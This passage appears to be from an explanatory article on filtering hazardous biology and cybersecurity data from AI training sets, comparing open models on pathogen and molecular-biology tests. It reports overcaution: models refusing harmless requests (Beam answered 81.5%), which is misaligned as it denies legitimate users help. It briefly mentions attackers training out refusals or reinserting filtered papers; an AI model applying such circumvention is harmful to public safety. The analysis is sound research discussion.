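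Refusal training can also make a model less helpful with harmless requests. In Reflection's safety test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. The harmless score fell by about a tenth during reinforcement learning on safety and mostly recovered when Reflection merged that model with its more capable one. Beam did better on ordinary biology, answering 97.2% of benign questions in a separate test. Unanswered harmless requests are a loss for legitimate users, just as lower exam scores are, so a fair assessment would compare the losses from filtering with those from refusal training, not with a model that has no safeguards. However, an attacker can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

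### Comparing gpt-oss with other open models

Outsiders can at least compare a filtered model with models from other companies. While assessing Beam, Reflection ran tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio on 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Guessing therefore scores far below the 25% expected on ordinary four-choice questions.

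| Test | Questions | Reference score for human experts | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 43.2–59.3% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 48.3–61% |

Every model, including gpt-oss, beat the experts' reference score on both tests. The pathogen test covers isolating viruses, altering their genes and growing them in cells. Biosecurity specialists chose the organisms for their potential as weapons. gpt-oss can clearly still answer virology questions despite OpenAI's filter. The filter may have targeted a much narrower set of facts than the test covers, or gpt-oss may have used long reasoning to work out answers that were not in its training data.

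The results say very little about how much biology the filter cost. The most one could hope to read from them is a gap between gpt-oss and some other model, and that gap is a sum:

gap = effect of the filter + size + other training data + later training + refusals

One measured gap is not enough to calculate five unknown quantities. Beam has about four times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, has more than twenty times as many. Most of the other models are also newer and come from companies with their own collections of scientific text.

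Refusals may also have lowered gpt-oss's scores. Reflection counted refusals on the molecular biology and pathogen tests as wrong answers, so any question gpt-oss declined would lower its score even if it had lost no knowledge. On another of SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss declined 61.3% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other models declined 35.9% or fewer.

The models' scores on the pathogen test span only 12.7 points, and this spread could also be luck, because with only 100 questions two models could differ by almost 14 points by chance. Reflection ran each model three times, which helps somewhat but can't make up for the small number of questions.

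Removing security data lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's exploit test by 9.5 points, based on a comparison with an otherwise similar version. The model still outperformed its predecessor, K3, because extra training more than made up for the loss. Someone who saw only the scores for K3 and K3.1 Pro might conclude that removing the data had no effect or even helped. Improvements between releases could hide a loss in medicine or immunology from users in the same way.

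### Secrecy and its likely reasons

Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, complained in August 2025 that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. On filtering, she told Goldman, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She particularly objects to the suggestion, which she attributes to OpenAI, that training corpora are too large for anyone to know what is in them. EleutherAI screened its own corpus with little compute, which is good evidence against that suggestion, at least for a corpus of that size.

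Her criticism applies better to products than to research. Anthropic published its filtering experiment in the same month, but it has not made clear whether it filters Claude's training data in a similar way.

Biderman attributes the silence to competition and copyright. A company's choice of data is one of its main advantages over rivals, and a detailed account of a corpus could help an author or publisher who wants to sue. Security is a plausible third reason, although she does not mention it. An attacker with a published list of filtered terms would know which papers to feed back into an open model.

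All three are better reasons to keep the data secret than to keep the loss in capability secret. A company could state that its filter lowered scores in immunology by two points, and give the margin of error, without revealing its sources or its list of terms. Competition might still discourage such disclosure, since few companies like to advertise that a product got worse. Many may also have no figure to give. Training a full-sized unfiltered model for comparison could double the cost of pretraining, and a developer who tested the filter on a small model may have assumed that the large one would behave the same way.

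### What adoption shows

One can reasonably argue that the loss of capability must be tolerable because developers keep filtering. OpenAI used its filter in GPT-4o, a commercial product in a very competitive market, and then used it again. Moonshot removed security data from a model that it markets largely for its coding ability. The developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out viral sequences even though virologists are among the models' natural users.

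This is fairly persuasive about general capability loss. A large loss in coding or reasoning would hurt sales and public rankings, and the company would know about it even if nobody else did.

The argument is much weaker for capability losses in fields adjacent to the hazardous knowledge. Virologists and immunologists are a tiny share of a general-purpose model's customers, so a developer could make the product considerably worse for them and hardly notice. Developers' adoption of filtering shows that they accept these losses, which mostly fall on other people.

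Developers may also have reasons to filter that are unrelated to how little capability a model loses. Moonshot announced its removal a week after China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. The company did not link the two, but a developer facing such rules might accept a real loss of capability to comply with them. Filtering also earns favourable headlines regardless of how much of an ability it removes.

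Finally, a filter can leave a model's other capabilities nearly intact because it barely reduces the hazardous ones. K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of its measured success at writing exploits, and gpt-oss still beats the experts' reference score on dangerous pathogens. If these models lost almost nothing else, that would show that light removal does little damage to other capabilities, but not how much a model would lose from removal thorough enough to stop a determined attacker.

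Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison as Moonshot. Moonshot could add to its comparison at little expense because it already has both versions of the model. Testing them on ordinary coding, code review and fixing known flaws would give the first direct measurement of how much capability a model of that size loses when cybersecurity data is removed.
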